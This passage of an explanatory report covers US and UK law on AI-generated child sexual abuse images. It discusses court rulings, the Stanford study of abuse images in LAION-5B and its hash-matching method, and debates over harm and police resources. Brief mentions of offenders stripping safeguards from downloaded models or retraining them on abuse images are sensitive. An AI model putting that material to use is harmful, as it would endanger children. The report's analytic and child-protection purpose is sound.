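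Pennsylvania legislators had already changed state law in 2024 and 2025 to classify AI-generated sexual images of minors as CSAM and to create a state offence of digital forgery. They acted after a scandal involving nearly 50 girls at Lancaster Country Day School. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in March 2026 that a judge had ordered the boys responsible to perform 60 hours of community service and stay away from the victims, among other measures. An adult convicted in federal court of producing similar images could face at least five years in prison.

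Prosecutors declined to charge the Lancaster school for failing to report the images to the police, citing a gap in the reporting law. A bill to close the gap passed the state Senate unanimously in November 2025 and was still before the House in February. Schools elsewhere have also hesitated to report such images. 404 Media's *What Was She Supposed to Report?* described a high school in Washington state whose administrators did not tell police that students had used AI to "undress" about seven classmates.

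Juvenile proceedings are usually closed, so reporters cannot follow a case like Radnor's through court filings as they did with O'Connor's and Strahler's. 404 Media relied instead on parents, emails and messages. These sources give a fuller account of how the school treated the girls than a court file would, but a less certain one of what the boy did. The takedown duty would not have helped the girls much, because a removal request has to identify an image well enough for the platform to find it, and nobody knew whether the videos were online.

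### Private possession when the child is real

The defence that succeeded in Wisconsin fails wherever a defendant has recordings of real abuse, because *Osborne* allows the government to punish people for possessing them, even at home. Arguing that the drawings on his phone were artificial would not have helped O'Connor, because prosecutors did not need the drawings to convict him.

Morphed images raise a harder question, because making one need not involve abusing anyone. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered this in *United States of America v. Clifford Laverne Mecham, Jr* (2020), a Texas case in which a man had put the faces of four young relatives onto pornography of adults. The grand jury charged him only with possession. Judge Gregg Costa, writing for the court, upheld the conviction, reasoning that such pictures harm a real child's reputation and emotional well-being.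 But the court ordered a new sentencing because the trial judge had wrongly applied an increase meant for sadistic images.

The Second Circuit and the Sixth, which covers Ohio, had already reached the same view on the First Amendment. The Eighth Circuit disagreed in 2014, in the case of a man who had put a girl's face on an adult's body. It relied on *United States v. Stevens* (2010), a case about animal cruelty videos in which the Supreme Court had linked the child pornography exception to the underlying abuse. No child had been abused to make the picture, so the Eighth Circuit treated it as protected speech. It still upheld his conviction for distributing it, finding that the government's interest in protecting the girl was strong enough.

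The law on private possession of morphed images is still not completely settled. Costa noted in a footnote that the Texas defendant had not raised a privacy claim like the one in *Stanley*, and the court left open whether such a claim could protect someone charged only with keeping morphed images. A defendant could argue that a picture nobody else sees cannot damage a child's reputation. The Texas case weakens that argument, because a technician found the images when the man took his computer in for repair.

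That argument would have helped Strahler and the Radnor boy little. Strahler made the pictures of the boys and posted them online. The Radnor police had no video that anyone could be accused of possessing, and the charge they brought was harassment.

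## Open image models, training data and the claim of a victimless crime

The Wisconsin ruling depended on there being no real child in the charged images. Some people go further and ask whether such images harm anyone. 404 Media took up that question in its essay on the "victimless crime", published the week after the arrest was announced. The essay opens by acknowledging the suggestion that generated images might even help paedophiles avoid contact with children. It replies that image generators learn from millions of photographs of real people, including children, and from some images of real abuse.

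Nobody seriously disputes that open image models were trained on ordinary photographs. The claim that they were also trained on abuse images needs evidence, and most of it comes from one study of one dataset. Supporters of a ban also argue that offenders use generated images to groom children, and Anderegg is charged with sending some to a boy. Sending such an image to a child can harm that child, but this doesn't show that an image kept private has a victim.

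### The abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of more than five billion links to pictures on the web, with their captions. LAION, a non-profit, compiled it automatically, and developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion. Anyone training a model on the list has to download the pictures separately.

David Thiel, then chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, set out to measure how much abuse material the links led to. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, relied mainly on digital fingerprints, or hashes, which identify known abuse images without a researcher having to look at them. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Thiel described the method:

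1. The team took the entries that LAION's own software had rated most likely to be pornographic and submitted their links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that recognises known abuse images.
2. Staff at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, who could legally view the matches, checked them.
3. The team searched the dataset for entries similar to the confirmed ones and put those through PhotoDNA as well.
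4. Software from Thorn, a child safety group, flagged possible abuse images that nobody had catalogued, and the Canadian centre reviewed the likeliest.
5. The team compared the dataset with a list of exact fingerprints from NCMEC.

The team found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside reviewers confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). This was an undercount, because about 30% of the links the team checked were dead. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true number could be two to five times what the team had found.

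LAION had tried to filter out such material with keywords and its own image-recognition software, but its lead engineer wrote in a public chat in 2021 that there was "no guarantee all of them are out". Thiel believed LAION could have removed every known abuse image if it had worked with a child safety organisation from the start.

### What LAION and the model companies did

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, a day before Stanford published the study, and released a cleaned version the following August. In *Releasing Re-LAION-5B*, LAION (2024) reported removing 2,236 links that matched fingerprints from Thiel and two child protection organisations. Anyone comparing the old and new lists could have picked out the illegal links, so LAION hid them among tens of millions of others that it removed at the same time. It also complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist,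 although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months.

LAION called 2,236 an upper bound and said the figure refuted claims of "many thousands" of links. The bound applies only to images that the child protection organisations already knew about, so the total could be higher. The figure is also a little over twice the number Stanford had confirmed, which is within Thiel's range.

404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* said that any model trained on the dataset had been trained on abusive material. This is overstated, because developers could train on only part of the dataset. Stability AI, which funded it, told 404 Media that it had used a filtered subset. Thiel said the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on a broad cross-section of the dataset that included the pornographic entries, where most of the abuse images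 were.

Cleaning the dataset did not change models that had already learned from it, and Thiel thought that most of the harm came from the models. An older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion stayed on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets, until the company Runway removed it on 29 August 2024. Runway called the removal a planned retirement of old code, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. A Berkeley researcher had asked the company about the model days earlier. The removal made new downloads harder but did not affect copies people already had. Old copies of the dataset also remained. In *Legal issue(s)*, a Hugging Face employee, yjernite, asked one uploader to update or remove what appeared to be the original version.

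LAION-5B was not the only affected dataset. In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported finding nearly 680 known or suspected abuse images and other harmful images of minors in NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 pictures that researchers had used to build software that detects nudity. More than 120 showed victims whom the centre knew or could identify, according to its *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*. The software was meant to help moderators, but the people in those pictures have good reason to object whether or not anyone generates new abuse images.

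### Combining innocent pictures and learning from abuse

A model doesn't need abuse images in its training data to produce CSAM. It can learn what children look like from ordinary photographs and what sexual activity looks like from adult pornography, then combine the two. 404 Media noted that this was the usual theory of how generators produced such images before the Stanford study.

The Stanford study qualified that theory. Thiel wrote that abuse images in the training data probably had some effect on a model's output, but not necessarily a drastic one beyond the model's ability to combine the two concepts. The study counted images in the dataset and did not measure how a model would behave without them. Thiel was more worried about repeated copies of the same image, which could reinforce a particular victim's likeness. Because a model can combine the two concepts, removing every abuse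 image would not make it safe, and Thiel suggested leaving out either explicit material or images of children altogether.

The evidence of harm is stronger when someone deliberately retrains a model. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images and gets them taken down, found a webpage linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named abuse victims. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on a new law, reports this finding and adds that offenders train models on abuse images or on pictures of a specific child. When a new picture shows an identifiable abuse victim, the crime has a real victim by any ordinary definition.

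The essay's argument is less convincing for a picture that resembles nobody in particular. People may still feel wronged by the use of a model trained on images of their abuse, and Dan Sexton of the IWF told 404 Media that keeping such images out of datasets matters greatly to victims. But in that case the wrong lies mainly in collecting and using the original images, and it's hard to say how much each new picture adds to it.

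### Could generators increase demand for real abuse images?

Training data may also revive the market argument that the Supreme Court accepted in *Osborne*. In the Wisconsin concurrence, Judge Lee raised the possibility that generators increase demand for the real abuse images used to train them, but found too little evidence in the record to decide.

The LAION findings alone give this theory little support. LAION collected the abuse images by accident while copying links from the web, and there is no sign that anyone produced or sold an image to get it into the dataset. Deliberate retraining is more relevant because people who want a specialised model can use real abuse images to make one. The UK government says that some offenders sell such models at a significant profit. Prosecutors would still have to show that this trade encourages new abuse or wider circulation of existing images, since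 a seller might use an old collection.

The factsheet also casts doubt on the Supreme Court's 2002 prediction that generated images would drive real ones from the market. It describes groups in which offenders trade newly made images of real abuse for access. If members value an image because it records real abuse, they may not accept a generated one instead.

### Does viewing lead to offending?

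In the Wisconsin case, the government argued that generated images encourage abuse, which is the opposite of the suggestion that they might keep people away from children. The Seventh Circuit found the research inconclusive and listed its sources in a footnote.

In a 2021 study that the judges cited, the US Sentencing Commission found that 43.9% of possession offenders had also engaged in "aggravating conduct", earlier or at the same time. This gives the government only limited support, because the study looked only at people convicted of federal child pornography offences and did not show that the images caused the other conduct. In 2012 the commission had concluded that most research did not show that viewing child pornography causes sex offences in the absence of other risk factors. A 2009 paper by Kevin Williams and colleagues left open whether fantasies encourage behaviour, replay past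 behaviour, or share a cause with it, such as sex drive.

All this work predates the current generators, and none of it supports the claim that generated images protect children by giving offenders a substitute. Lawmakers who want to ban private possession because viewing leads to abuse also need better evidence.

### The dispute over police resources

Jeremy Malcolm, of the Center for Online Safety and Liberty, opposes treating fictional material as a record of abuse. In *Drawing the line*, Malcolm (2025) argued that doing so diverts resources from real children and mostly catches artists, authors and LGBTQ+ people. One example is a 17-year-old girl in Costa Rica whom police arrested over artwork on her blog. Malcolm would reserve the term CSAM for material documenting an actual crime against an identifiable victim.

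The main evidence for the diversion comes from the UK. Citing a report by the center, Malcolm wrote that UK prosecutions over real abuse images had fallen by nearly 60% since 2016–17, while those over fictional material had risen by about a third and now made up roughly 40% of the total. These figures don't show that one change caused the other. If the two categories account for all the prosecutions, the rise in fictional cases is about a ninth the size of the fall in real ones. Most of the fall must then have another explanation, unless fictional cases take far more work.

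Malcolm's argument is strongest for drawings and novels, which nobody could mistake for evidence of abuse. Investigators may have to look into a photorealistic image before they can tell whether there is a child to rescue. The government said in the Wisconsin appeal that officers would waste time searching for children who do not exist. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, told The Washington Post that generated images could "bury the actual sex abuse content", as Deseret News (2024) reported. Images that never leave someone's computer don't add to this work, and those that reach investigators add to it whether or not they are legal, so a ban would help only by reducing the number that reach them.

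It is unclear how often investigators face this problem. In early 2024, Thiel said in the Stanford Law School podcast *The Legal & Technical Challenges of Computer-Generated CSAM* that the share of images specialists could not distinguish from photographs was still fairly low but growing. In the Wisconsin case, Meta noted in its original report that the image looked computer-generated. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF identified 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. These counts partly reflect how hard the IWF searches for such material.

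### Private models and hosted services

When someone runs an open image model on their own computer, no company sees their prompts or the images it produces. The user can also remove the built-in safeguards or retrain the model. Stability AI told 404 Media that it filtered requests and outputs on its own platform, but those filters don't apply to downloaded copies. Pfefferkorn noted that developers' terms of use often forbid illegal uses, but nobody can thoroughly enforce them.

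Police are therefore most likely to learn of private use through something else the user does, as when Anderegg allegedly sent images through Instagram. If he had kept them to himself, investigators might have found them only by searching his laptop for another reason.

Prosecutors said Strahler, the Ohio defendant, had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone and had accessed more than 100 web-based models. Beck thought this probably meant he had sought out models designed for adult content. A company that hosts a model can refuse requests, record them or close a user's account, and authorities can pressure it to act. But a company that sells sexual images may have little reason to scrutinize requests. App stores can also limit access to these tools. In July 2026, San Francisco's city attorney wrote to Apple and Google demanding that they remove 13 "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs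 into fake nudes.

### Marketplaces and requests

Some websites let people share image models and the pictures they make with them. In December 2023, 404 Media reported that users of one popular platform, backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, were creating images that "could be considered child pornography". It also obtained internal messages from OctoML, whose technology powered the platform, showing that the company thought some images might qualify as child pornography but decided to keep working with the platform. The messages are good evidence that OctoML knew of the risk, but they don't establish that any particular image was illegal.

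Allegations in the criminal cases suggest a smaller trade in individual requests. Anderegg allegedly took such requests, and O'Connor allegedly offered to make abuse material for payment. The 404 Media essay says Anderegg was accused of "commissioning requests from others", which could suggest that he ordered images, but he was accused of making them for other people. Neither man has been convicted of selling a generated image.

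### Duties on developers and hosts

In the United States, online services must report apparent child pornography to NCMEC when they become aware of it, but they don't have to look for it. Neither this duty nor the Take It Down Act's removal rule requires a developer to check its training data or test a model before releasing it.

British law goes further and already prohibits making, possessing or distributing AI-generated CSAM, with no exception for the home like the one in *Stanley*. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) contrasted the two countries' laws after the Anderegg decision. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "CSA image-generator", meaning something made or adapted to create such images. The maximum sentence is five years. The offence covers programs, electronic files and services,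 and company officers are liable if they consent to it. A website that unknowingly hosts such a tool is protected if it removes the tool promptly on finding out. The offence did not take effect when the Act became law, and the official legislation site lists it as prospective.

The government says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models to produce CSAM. The Act has no blanket exemption for developers, so their protection depends on what a tool was made or adapted to do. The offence would probably not cover a general-purpose model with weak safeguards, but it would cover a version retrained to produce abuse images.

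A developer who tests whether a model can produce CSAM may commit a crime if it does. The Act also lets ministers authorise testers, who may include AI companies and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), according to the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. This power does not make testing compulsory. The IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* called for developers to build in protections from the start and to block known abuse images from their training data.

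In November 2026 Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, proposed tougher requirements for how platforms deal with CSAM, including AI-generated material, with fines of up to 10% of global revenue, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026). Many platforms find abuse images by fingerprint matching, which detects only images that have already been catalogued and so will miss newly generated ones.

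Prosecutors have not charged a model developer or host in the Wisconsin, Alaska, Ohio or Pennsylvania cases. Every defendant is accused of using the tools or handling abuse images.
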